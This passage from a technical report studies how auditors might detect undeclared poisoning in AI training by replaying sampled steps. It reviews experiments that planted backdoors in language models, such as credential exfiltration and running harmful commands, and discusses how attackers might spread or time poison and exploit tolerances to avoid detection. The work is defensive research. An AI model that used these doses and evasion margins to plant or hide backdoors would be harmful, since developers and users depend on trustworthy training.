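One option is to add the differences as vectors, with one entry per weight, and test whether the sum is longer than noise alone would make it. This can detect a shift in any direction, but it also includes the noise from every weight. If there are P weights with equal and independent noise, the earlier ratio, D√q/(Tσ), must reach about √(3√(2P)) for the result to be three standard deviations above the honest average. That threshold is 65 for a million weights and 366 for a billion. In the example, replaying all 10,000 steps gives a ratio of only 10, so the attack would escape. The shift an attacker can hide still grows as the square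 root of T, but it is much larger than under the earlier test.

The auditor may be able to narrow the search. For the complaints model, the auditor could write false examples about each of the company's products, compute how training on them would move the weights, and test the pooled differences in those directions. Each suspicion needs its own test, and the auditor has to allow for the extra false alarms that come with running several. The auditor could also learn a direction from half of the checks and test it on the other half. Using the same checks for both would be misleading, because the auditor could always find some direction in which the noise in those checks happened to line up.

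Fang and colleagues also consider direction, though for a different purpose. They argue that noise harms training most when it changes an update's direction, so honest replays should agree especially well on direction. They suggest setting the tolerance to a multiple of the length of the shorter update, reported or replayed. A multiple of one stopped all the forgery attacks they considered. However, two updates can pass that test while pointing almost 60 degrees apart, so a small dose of poison could easily pass too.

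Finally, D is a simple total in this model. Each replay starts from the reported checkpoint, so it measures only the shift added in that step. Because later training may amplify or undo that shift, D could understate or overstate the effect on the finished model.

### Tests that can stop early

So far the auditor has fixed the number of checks in advance. In a sequential test, the auditor updates the evidence after each check and stops when the evidence is strong enough. Statisticians developed such tests for inspecting factory output in the 1940s and 1950s. Ker left them for future work and expected them to behave rather differently from tests on a fixed collection.

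In the example, the sequential likelihood-ratio test compares the hypothesis that the average difference is 0, as in an honest run, with the hypothesis that it is 0.1, as in a run with poison in every step.

1. The auditor chooses acceptable error rates, say 5% for rejecting an honest run and 5% for passing a poisoned one. These give two limits, ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and its negative, −2.94.
2. The score starts at zero, and the auditor replays a randomly chosen step.
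3. If the difference is x, the auditor adds 0.1 × (x − 0.05) to the score. This is the logarithm of how much more probable x is with poison than without it. A difference of 1.2 adds 0.115, and a difference of −0.4 subtracts 0.045.
4. The auditor rejects the run if the score reaches 2.94, passes it if the score reaches −2.94, and otherwise replays another step.

This takes about 530 replays on average, whether the run is honest or poisoned. A fixed pooled test with the same error rates needs about 1,080. Some audits will take much longer than average, so the auditor needs enough budget to finish them or a rule for stopping them. A pass means only that a shift of 0.1 per step is unlikely, and an attacker who uses a tenth of that shift will usually pass.

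The cumulative-sum test suits poison that starts partway through a run. The auditor takes the checked steps in the order in which they occurred and keeps a running total S, starting at zero. After each difference x, the new total is

S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

where k is an allowance, usually half the shift that the auditor wants to catch. Noise makes the total rise for a while, but the allowance pulls it back down. A steady shift larger than k makes it climb, and the auditor raises an alarm when it passes a limit h. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long honest stretch doesn't build up credit that would hide a later attack.

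Suppose the attacker puts the whole shift of 1,000 into the last 2,500 of the 10,000 steps, or 0.4 per step. The auditor replays a random quarter of the steps and sets k = 0.2 and h = 20. Standard approximations give a false alarm in about 4% of honest runs. Once the attack begins, the alarm comes after an average of about 93 checks, or 370 steps, when the attacker has made 15% of the intended shift. An auditor working during training could stop the run at that point. This requires the trainer to commit to each step and the auditor to randomly select steps to check as the run proceeds, as in the update-by-update arrangement of *Training Witnesses*.

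These settings suit a concentrated attack. If the attacker spread the same total shift over the whole run, each step would shift by 0.1, which is below the allowance, and the alarm would take about 3,200 checks on average to go off, more than the 2,500 in the full audit. A simple sum over all 2,500 checks has a ratio of 5 and would almost certainly find the attack. An auditor who doesn't know the attack's timing could keep several totals with different allowances, with a stricter limit on each to reduce false alarms.

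### Dishonest workers in distributed training

Experiments with distributed training show how much an attacker gains when a defence doesn't use information from earlier steps. In distributed training, many machines, called workers, each compute a gradient from their own data, and a central server combines the gradients into one step. Some workers may send false gradients. Common defences replace the average with something like a median, so a few extreme values can't change the result much.

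Attackers can get round these defences by keeping each false gradient within the normal spread of honest ones and pushing the same way in every round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that this weakness affects every rule whose result stays the same when the workers' names are shuffled in each round. A rule that uses only the current round's gradients is of this type, since it has no record of which workers deviated before. With enough workers, there are training problems on which any such rule leaves an error of at least order fσ²/μ, however long training continues, where f is the fraction of dishonest workers, σ² is the variance of honest gradients, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves.

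Their remedy is to have each worker send a running average of its gradients, known as worker momentum:

new average = (1 − β) × current gradient + β × previous average

Here β is a weight between 0 and 1, not the detection power. With β = 0.99, the average covers roughly the last 100 gradients. By the paper's estimate, this cuts the variance of honest submissions to about a hundredth, and so their spread to about a tenth. Averaging doesn't shrink a steady false push, so one that was a tenth as large as the noise is now about the same size as the noise, and the server's robust rule has a much better chance of limiting it.

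Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with centred clipping, a rule that limits how far any submission can pull the result from the previous round's. They trained an image classifier on 25 workers, of which five were dishonest in most tests and 11 in one. Momentum generally helped all the rules they tried. Combined with centred clipping, it came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers, even against attacks coordinated over time. Their proof for centred clipping covers cases where up to a tenth of workers are dishonest.

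Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, keep the history on the server instead. The server adds up each worker's gradients over a short window and a long one, and removes any worker whose total is too far from that of a typical worker. Over T rounds, honest workers' totals drift apart by an amount proportional to √T, while a steady bias in one worker's gradients shifts its total by an amount proportional to T. The pooled replay test relies on the same difference in growth. In one experiment, a dishonest worker behaved normally for half a pass through the data and then began to bias its gradients. The distance between its total and the others soon grew linearly.

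The test used ten workers, four of them dishonest, on a task where honest workers alone reach 91.7% accuracy. Against an attack that stayed within the normal spread of gradients, the method reached about 92%, while the defences without memory reached between 21% and 33%.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues then designed attacks against their own thresholds. One attack was just small enough that the server removed no one, and accuracy fell to about 89%. When the attack was slightly stronger, the server removed some of the attackers and accuracy recovered. On a harder task with 100 kinds of image, accuracy was about 60% under the weaker version, compared with about 68% under the earlier attack that hid within the normal spread of gradients. They proved that pushes below the thresholds have a negligible effect on whether training converges. The measured losses are much smaller than those of the other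 defences, but an eight-point difference in accuracy might still matter to a customer.

Later work found weaknesses in momentum-based defences too. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) reports that redesigned attacks can get round centred clipping even when workers use momentum. Using past gradients helps, but an attacker who knows how the server uses them may still get past the defence.

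History also helps only if the auditor can connect observations over time. Karimireddy and colleagues show that if a different set of workers can be dishonest in each round, their impossibility result applies to every algorithm. Allen-Zhu and colleagues allow some changes of identity by restarting detection after each long window. In a replay audit of a single trainer, the auditor can pool over the entire run and doesn't need to know which machine caused each difference. If the auditor keeps a separate total for each machine, an insider could move the changes from one machine to another.

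*SENTINEL* (2026) is designed for training in which each machine computes one part of the network and passes its output to the next. Verifiers compare the outputs with running averages. One false output can corrupt the outputs that follow and lead the verifiers to flag honest machines further down the line. When a fault is detected, *SENTINEL* therefore replaces the affected signals with running averages. Replay from checkpoints largely avoids blaming honest machines for earlier faults, because each replay begins from the reported starting point, whether or not that point is correct.

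These experiments support pooling but don't show how well it would work in a replay audit. The server compares gradients from different data, so its noise includes the ordinary variation between batches. A replay uses the same recorded batch, so only numerical noise should remain, which would make σ much smaller. On the other hand, the attacks were meant to spoil the whole model, so it was easy to see from the loss of accuracy when they succeeded. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate, open problem. A backdoor may need much smaller deviations and leave accuracy unchanged.

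### Earliness and duration

All these tests add up differences between the declared training and what actually happened. They can't find poison that is part of the declared training, because replay reproduces it. The arrival times of data items can still help find it, and datasets often include them.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, use these dates to describe an attack without counting the poisoned examples. They argue that an attacker who can post one false page online can often post thousands, so a defence that assumes a small number may fail quickly. It is harder to have started earlier. They define two measures:

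earliness = end of data collection − date of the earliest poisoned item + 1

duration = date of the latest poisoned item − date of the earliest + 1

If a company collects data until December, and an attacker adds false items from August to October, the attack has an earliness of five months and a duration of three. Removing genuine items also counts as poisoning.

Temporal aggregation is a defence that trains a separate classifier for each period and lets the latest k classifiers vote. Each classifier learns only from the data of the last n periods. An attack with an earliness of τ periods can therefore affect at most the last τ classifiers. The attack cannot change the result, however many examples it poisons, if the winning label leads every other label by at least τ votes among the earlier classifiers, or by at least τ + 1 votes when ties favour the other label.

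If an attack lasts τ periods, it affects a block of at most τ + n − 1 classifiers, because each period's data goes into n classifiers. The winning label must have a large enough lead among the unaffected classifiers wherever the block lies. With 24 classifiers, n = 1 and a six-month attack, the block contains six classifiers, so the label must lead by at least six votes among the other 18, for example by 12 to 6. With n = 3, the block grows to eight, and the label needs a lead of at least eight among the remaining 16.

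Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which the classifiers sorted into 41 categories. They simulated monthly updates and tested on headlines from the last 35 months. A single classifier trained on the latest month was right 54% of the time, and voting reduced accuracy only slightly. With 24 classifiers and n = 1, Wang and Feizi could prove that a sizable share of the predictions would survive any attack that began no more than 8 to 11 months before the end of collection, or that lasted no more than 6 to 9 months.

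The guarantee requires that attackers can't set the dates. They can choose when to post an item, or block a genuine item and reinsert it later, but they must not be able to backdate an item to before the attack began. Publication dates, or the dates when a company first saw each item, may meet this condition. An insider who can edit the database could violate it, but a company could guard against that by committing to each month's data as it arrives.

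A slow attack is the worst case for this defence. If poisoned examples arrive throughout the collection period, they may affect all the classifiers, and the time limits guarantee nothing. Wang and Feizi note that with a small n, the voting also gives some protection against a limited number of them, whenever they arrive.

The dates refer to when data became available, not when the model trained on them. A training program usually shuffles its dataset, so items an attacker posted in one week may appear in batches throughout the run. An attack can therefore have a short duration in Wang and Feizi's sense and still contaminate thousands of steps. To an auditor, the poisoned items could look thinly spread in the training record but concentrated in the collection record.

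In the experiment, Wang and Feizi built all the classifiers on the same language model, which somebody else had already trained, and trained only a small final layer for each month. This took little compute, but the guarantee doesn't cover poison in the shared model's training data. Training a separate large language model for each month and running all 24 for every answer would take far more compute.

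Their calculation may still be useful in an investigation. Applied to data that are already poisoned, it gives the minimum earliness and duration an attack would have needed to change a particular prediction. If the voting classifiers agree so strongly that only an attack of seven months or more could have changed the result, an auditor can rule out a brief intrusion as the explanation.

Bose and Lessard (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, study attackers who adjust their poison as training proceeds. They point out that most guarantees assume the attacker alters the dataset once, before training starts. But someone who supplies feedback to a model that keeps learning can watch how it responds and choose the next false item accordingly. Earlier research found such attackers significantly more powerful. Bose and Lessard calculate upper limits on the damage these attackers can do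 and use those limits to design more robust learning methods. In the replay model, such an attacker could save the poison for the steps at which the model responds most strongly, instead of dividing D equally, and get a larger effect from the same total shift.

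## Experiments on how much poison is needed and whether timing matters

So far this report has assumed the attacker's total dose. Researchers have measured it by poisoning models in experiments. They mostly put the poison in the training dataset, so it was declared, and an honest replay would reproduce it. Their results are still a guide to undeclared poison, because an example changes the weights the same way whether or not it is in the log.

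### A percentage or a number

Early experiments measured the dose as a share of the dataset. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens in most runs. It taught the models to respond to a trigger by producing gibberish, repeating private text from the prompt or complying with harmful requests, or to favour certain products and false facts in any conversation. Every behaviour except compliance with harmful requests measurably survived further training to make the models helpful and harmless assistants.

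They also tried smaller doses of the gibberish poison. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% (a million tokens) was still clearly effective. The effect was not clear at 0.0001%, the lowest rate they tried.

All these models trained on the same amount of text, so the results are consistent with poisoning requiring either a fixed percentage of the data or a fixed number of examples. For a dataset ten times as large, an attacker would need ten times as many poisoned examples in the first case and the same number in the second.

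Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested these rules against each other. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran each setup with three random seeds, training 72 models in total.

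Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents to try to make models produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity per token by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. This is roughly consistent with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who found no clear effect with 100,000 tokens but did find one with a million.

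Whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents matters a great deal for sampling a large run. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a run of that size uses 4 million tokens per step, or 3.75 million steps. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the data would have to plant almost nine million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, and about nine steps in ten would contain at least one. Almost any small sample would include a contaminated step. If 250 documents are enough, at most one step in 15,000 is contaminated.

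Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough at that scale, and *Hubble* gives some reason to doubt it. Wei and colleagues inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into training data, repeating some of them up to 256 times. A model with 8 billion parameters memorized them less well when trained on 500 billion tokens than when trained on 100 billion, so more clean text did dilute the effect of the insertions.

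Ordinary text may compete with a memorised passage but do little to weaken a backdoor, because it rarely contains the trigger. No one has tested this explanation. Another possible explanation is that Souly and colleagues mostly enlarged the model and the dataset together. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the dilution. When the researchers kept the model the same size, they varied the amount of data only fourfold, so a small model trained on far more data might need more poison.

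Their fine-tuning experiments varied the clean data much more. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They also taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to switch from English to German. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the trigger work more than 80% of the time. They fitted a curve to these results:

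success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^N)

where n is the size of the dataset and N the number of poisoned examples. On this curve, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger. The curve is a better guide to the trend than to the dose, because it reaches 80% at 32 to 37 examples, fewer than the models actually needed. Souly and colleagues also warn that other formulas could fit their data.

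### Dense and sparse batches

Souly and colleagues tested how the spacing of poisoned batches affects the amount of poison needed by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. Each batch held 1,024 pieces of text. They poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, replacing 10%, 25% or 50% of the text in each poisoned batch. The backdoor was again meant to make the model switch from English to German.

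The gaps between contaminated batches did not change the amount of poison needed when the batches had the same density of poisoned examples. Poisoning every fifth batch took more steps, but the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned examples. Denser batches required more poison in total, though this effect appeared only when each batch contained many poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of updates that include poison, so adding more to each update partly wastes it.

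Spreading poison over many steps therefore doesn't require more of it and may require less. An attacker who can plant only a few hundred documents has reason to spread them out even if no one is auditing the run. An insider with unlimited poison can instead use more of it in fewer steps.

Souly and colleagues also tested batches made up entirely of poison. Four of these, or about 4,100 pieces of text, were enough for a strong backdoor. They also fitted a curve to the Pythia results, which matches the experiment only if its dose is read as a number of full batches. On that reading, the trigger works about 14% of the time after one batch, 48% after two, 76% after three and 90% after four. An attacker willing to accept an unreliable backdoor might need to contaminate only one or two steps.

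### Early, late or throughout

The timing of the poison made little difference to how easily Pythia learned the backdoor. Souly and colleagues started from checkpoints at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the original 143,000, using the same learning rate each time. In all three cases, the backdoor was strong after four poisoned batches. When they used the original run's learning rates instead, the backdoor took a similar number of batches to learn, but the results were noisier at the earliest checkpoint, where the learning rate was higher.

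The order of the training data mattered more in fine-tuning, where the researchers measured the backdoor only after training ended. For Llama, they placed the poisoned examples at the start, at the end or at random throughout. Random placement worked best. Poison at the start was mostly ineffective because the clean examples that followed weakened or removed the backdoor.

Poison placed at the end of the run worked well with 100 or more examples if the learning rate stayed constant. It worked much less well if the learning rate fell steadily, because the last updates were very small. Random placement worked under both schedules. Twenty poisoned examples could create a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. This difference remains unexplained, though Souly and colleagues suspect that the earlier clean training had made the behaviour harder to learn.

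The same amount of poison can contaminate very different numbers of training steps. Training on 10,000 examples in batches of 32 takes 313 steps. If 100 of those examples are poisoned and scattered at random, they contaminate about 86 steps. Souly and colleagues paired each poisoned example with a clean refusal of a harmful request. If all 100 pairs come at the end, they fill only about seven steps.

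Wei and colleagues found that timing had a similar effect on memorisation. A model with a billion weights did not memorise passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training. It memorised more when the passages appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run.

### How quickly clean training erases a backdoor

Choi and colleagues found that a model's extra familiarity with recent training data soon declines. Backdoors can fade too, but sometimes slowly. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia until the trigger worked almost every time, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The trigger's success rate fell gradually, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been distributed. However, they compared only three distributions, and in one pair, the backdoor that weakened faster at first was the stronger one after 3,000 steps. They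 don't conclude whether dense or sparse poison lasts longer.

In another test, they trained Pythia on five fully poisoned batches just before the end of its original schedule, then finished the schedule with clean text. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of clean training removed about the same amount. At first, the poisoned model also switched language after some phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon corrected most of these mistakes, leaving the backdoor weaker but harder to discover by accident.

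Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour works much faster. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30%. Similar fine-tuning with 2,000 examples brought the rate in Pythia close to zero. However, these examples directly opposed the backdoor's behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor may not think to include them.

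Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor can also survive ordinary further training. They poisoned models during pretraining, the initial training on general text, and then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a harmful command chosen by the attacker. In the largest model, the trigger succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after training on example answers, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The success rate had been low at the end of pretraining, when the model hadn't yet learned the format for agent requests. An auditor who tested the model only at that point could have missed the backdoor.

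Attackers can also try to make a backdoor persist. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes two methods meant to help a backdoor survive later training. One adapts the trigger, and the other refines an already poisoned model. Experiments with simple, unoptimised poison may therefore underestimate the persistence a skilled attacker could achieve.

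### Harmful behaviour and larger models

Producing gibberish is a much simpler task than stealing data or misusing a computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that Souly and colleagues' result makes such attacks more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviour requires more poison.

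Hu and colleagues' results suggest that model size affects how well poisoning works. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, usually with 0.1% poison, or about 500,000 documents. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent ran the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the chance of success in a single attempt is lower. When the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, the final success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. When the trigger was an unusual string of symbols, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

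They tested smaller doses only with this weaker trigger and only in single runs. The success rate was 20.0% at the usual dose in the comparison run, 0.8% with a tenth as much poison, and 1.4% with 2,500 documents. They attribute the slight rise at the lowest dose to chance. A dose of 2,500 documents therefore left a trace of the backdoor, but the backdoor was far from reliable. The file-path trigger might need far fewer than 500,000 documents, but nobody has tested it at lower doses. Dose size alone is a poor guide to the danger, because the design of the poison also mattered. With the file-path trigger, another design had a success rate of 3.2% at the same dose, instead of 92.7%.

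*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer threshold in fine-tuning. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model to send out the user's credentials while carrying out a legitimate request, but only if the date fell in a certain year. Over 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those made up almost half the data, and success became common at about 1,000.

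This again suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Near the threshold, chance strongly affected the results. In four runs with identical amounts of data, the success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%, while the final training losses were almost the same.

Clean examples also helped to hide the backdoor. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors misfired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When there were more poisoned examples, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports the related finding that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can strengthen the poison's effect. In one of its experiments, clean data increased a model's preference for owls only if the poison included a trigger name. Developers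 can't assume that adding clean data will make poison harmless.

Evidence from larger models is scarce. *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English and French language models, includes two harmless backdoors that its developers deliberately added to switch the output to French or German. In the model with 24 billion weights, both triggers worked about 99% of the time. But each backdoor had 25,600 poisoned samples, about a hundred times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, so the result provides little evidence about the minimum. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports inconsistent results with the German trigger in the version with 8 billion weights and attributes them to the small amount of German in the training data. A backdoor's effectiveness may therefore depend on what the model has learned from clean data.

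*Winter Soldier* (2025) also used a low dose. Poison made up 0.003% of the tokens and taught a 360-million-parameter model to give secret responses to particular prompts. Statistical tests detected the effect very reliably, but each response was a single token, which is again a simple target.

### Plausible doses and numbers of steps

The table converts these doses into contaminated steps, assuming that a step contains one poisoned example unless the experiment says otherwise.

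| Experiment | Behaviour | Poisoned examples | Contaminated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo | Switching language | 50–90 | 50–90 |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning Llama | Complying with harmful requests | About 100 | About 7 at the end, or 86 spread out |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Producing gibberish | 250 | Up to 250 |
| Souly and colleagues, continuing Pythia's training | Switching language | About 4,100 | 4 |
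| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | Sending away credentials | About 1,000 | Up to 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining | Running a harmful command | 2,500 for a weak effect, 500,000 for a strong one | Up to 2,500, or probably most of the run |

For simple backdoors, an auditor should expect about 50 to a few thousand poisoned examples, spread over four to a few hundred steps. Training a model to take a harmful action may require about a thousand examples in fine-tuning. The number needed in pretraining to make the model do so reliably is uncertain by a factor of about 200. The number of contaminated steps need not grow as fast as the number of poisoned examples, because an attacker can put several in each batch. None of these experiments measured the minimum number of steps, so a determined attacker might need fewer.

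In a run of 1,000 segments, four fully poisoned steps could fit into a single segment, where they would probably cause a large deviation. If the attacker instead scattered 250 poisoned documents at random, the documents would land in about 221 segments, most of which would contain only one.

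## Experiments that replay part of the training

Replay can find 250 poisoned documents that an attacker has scattered through a long run only if one document in a large batch moves the weights by more than ordinary numerical noise. Several groups have measured this noise and designed replay checks that account for it.

### Why honest replays differ

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. A machine that kept three significant digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, rounding away each 0.4 in turn, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Real processors keep more digits, but a training step involves an enormous number of additions.

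*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains how the hardware changes this order. A graphics processor divides each calculation among thousands of threads that run at the same time, and different types of processor divide it differently because their computing units differ in number and size. Memory delays also vary and can change the order in which threads run. Software settings can fix the order on one type of processor, but they don't make it the same across types. Srivastava and colleagues got identical models when they repeated a training run on the same type of processor, but different models when they changed the type.

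*Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026), a study of robot control, reports a similar pattern. Resuming a run from a checkpoint was exact to the last bit, except when one run moved between NVIDIA A100 and A10 processors. For about two days, two of the runs also each continued as two separate processes from one checkpoint. Every later checkpoint was a valid continuation, but nobody could reproduce these runs exactly from their random seeds. An auditor who didn't know about the duplicate processes might mistake their effects for tampering.

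Using the same type of processor isn't enough to reproduce a run exactly if the software doesn't fix the order of operations. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated runs with the same starting weights, data order and seed, but without settings to enforce a fixed order of operations. In short fine-tuning runs, the losses matched for the first two steps and diverged at the third. They also compared three pretraining runs of a billion-weight model, two on one machine and one on another with the same type of processor. At least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed after the first step. The losses, recorded to only four digits, first differed between steps 7 and 26.

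### How quickly the differences grow

Chang and colleagues measured the gap between two pretraining runs as a share of the overall size of the weights:

relative distance = ‖W − W′‖ / ‖W‖

W and W′ are the weights of the two runs, and the double bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The relative distance was 0.0000025 after one step and about 0.02 after 100 steps, several thousand times as large. It was nearly the same whether or not the two runs shared a machine. The errors can compound because each step starts from weights that already differ.

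They also repeated an entire pretraining run of 69,369 steps. The rerun ended 94.4% as far from the original as a run with a different seed would have been. This difference was not visible in the rerun's loss on text outside the training data, which stayed within about 0.008 of the average for three original runs after step 10,000. *Backward-State Policy Is Part of the Learning Algorithm* (2026) likewise reports that repeating a run with the same seed changed the late training loss by only 0.001.

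The models' behaviour did change. Chang and colleagues gave all the models the same safety training and tested which jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round that training, worked on each. The success rates of individual prompts correlated at 0.985 for two models built on the same pretraining run. For models from separate runs with the same seed, the correlation was 0.84, barely higher than the 0.81 for runs with different seeds.

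An auditor therefore can't expect a repeat of the whole run to produce the same model, or treat a similar loss as proof of honest training. Restarting each replay from a reported checkpoint is much better, because the noise can grow only within one segment. Shorter segments mean less noise but more checkpoints to store. The growth over the first 100 steps may be an extreme case, since Su and colleagues found that honest differences were usually largest early in training.

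### What the tolerance lets through

The fine-tuning runs of Chang and colleagues illustrate how hard it is to set a tolerance. Two runs with identical settings ended 6.4 apart in Euclidean distance, compared with 34.3 for runs that used the same data in a different order. The team wanted a faster way to divide the work among the processors and needed to check that it would not alter the models. They set a limit of 8.0, or 1.25 times the distance between the identical runs, and a test run passed narrowly.

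They then retrained 12 models with the faster arrangement. The new versions were an average distance of 9.0 from the old ones, and only two were within the limit of 8.0. The team had not meant the limit to apply to all 12, but an auditor who used it would have rejected ten honest runs. Accepting all 12 would have required a limit of 10.3.

This higher limit leaves room for cheating. When there are a billion weights, unrelated changes are almost at right angles to one another, so their lengths combine as in Pythagoras's theorem. If the noise is 6.4, the largest hidden change that passes is about

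√(10.3² − 6.4²) ≈ 8.1

That is nearly a quarter of the effect of reshuffling all the fine-tuning data. Distance alone doesn't show what such a change could do, and a backdoor might need a much smaller one. Replaying one segment produces less noise than repeating a whole fine-tuning run, but the trade-off is the same. A single fixed tolerance has to be large enough for the noisiest honest segment, so an attacker can use the leftover tolerance in every less noisy segment.

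### Exact replay

Srivastava and colleagues reduce the noise between processors instead of tolerating it. The trainer calculates with more digits than the finished model needs and rounds the output of every layer. In their tests, they calculated with 64-bit numbers and rounded the results to 32 bits. Different processors usually disagree only in the last digits of the longer numbers, so rounding erases most of the differences.

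Rounding fails when two results fall on opposite sides of a boundary. If both parties round to whole numbers, and the trainer gets 2.4999 while the auditor gets 2.5001, one rounds to 2 and the other to 3, and their later calculations diverge. The trainer therefore logs whether it rounded values near a boundary up or down, and the auditor copies its choices.

The log must exclude values that are already close to a whole number. If the trainer gets 3.0001 and rounds down to 3, an auditor who gets 2.9999 would also round to 3, but following a logged instruction to round down would give 2. The trainer records the direction only for values within a set threshold of a rounding boundary.

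The team trained an image classifier with 23 million weights from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. They tested every pairing of trainer and auditor across three types of NVIDIA processor. The auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly in every pairing, but when the team used rounding without the log, the models still drifted apart. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, out of roughly 90 million for GPT-2 and 460 million for the classifier.

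Exact agreement also makes disputes easy to settle. Each party builds a tree of fingerprints from its own checkpoints, and if the two roots match, so do the runs. If they don't, a binary search finds the first disagreement:

1. The parties compare the fingerprints that cover the first half of the run.
2. If these differ, the first disagreement is in that half. Otherwise it is in the second half.
3. They divide the chosen half in two and repeat the comparison until they reach two neighbouring checkpoints, with agreement on the earlier one and disagreement on the later one.

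With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the training between those two checkpoints to decide who is right. The procedure therefore exposes a dishonest trainer and also protects an honest one from a false accusation.

In this form the auditor retrains the whole model, so the scheme is not sparse verification. But exact replay would work very well on a random sample of segments. An honest segment would always match, so α would be zero. Swapping even one training example would almost certainly change some of the weights, so β would be close to 1 however little poison a segment contained. Spreading the poison over more segments would therefore only make discovery more likely.

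The main obstacle is the extra time and storage required. With unoptimised code, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. After compression, the log took up about 96 megabytes per step for the image classifier and 20 for GPT-2. At that rate, a log of the classifier's full training run of about 78,000 steps would take up about 7.5 terabytes. An auditor who checks only a sample of segments needs only the log for those segments, but the trainer has to log every step because it can't know which segments the auditor will choose.

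In these tests, coarser rounding eliminated corrections without affecting accuracy, but it slowed training. Omitting the log would still be risky because a single uncorrected mismatch can make two runs diverge.

A dishonest trainer could also falsify the log. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would let the trainer choose only among slightly different versions of the honest model, because the data and settings would still have to match. They don't think the trainer could plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

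Exact replay is much faster than current cryptographic proofs of training, though those proofs don't require a trusted auditor. For one training step of a small image classifier, Srivastava and colleagues cite 22 minutes for a proof system, compared with six seconds to train and audit with their own method.

Other researchers have since pursued bit-exact checks for inference, the running of a finished model. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) cites work by Cankaya as an example. For training, Su and colleagues, who designed a competing scheme, estimated in 2026 that exact replay would add 4.75 times as much verification work as their scheme and need about 1,150 times as much storage. The largest models have to be trained across many machines, a case that Srivastava and colleagues left for future work.

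### Replaying only the last layers

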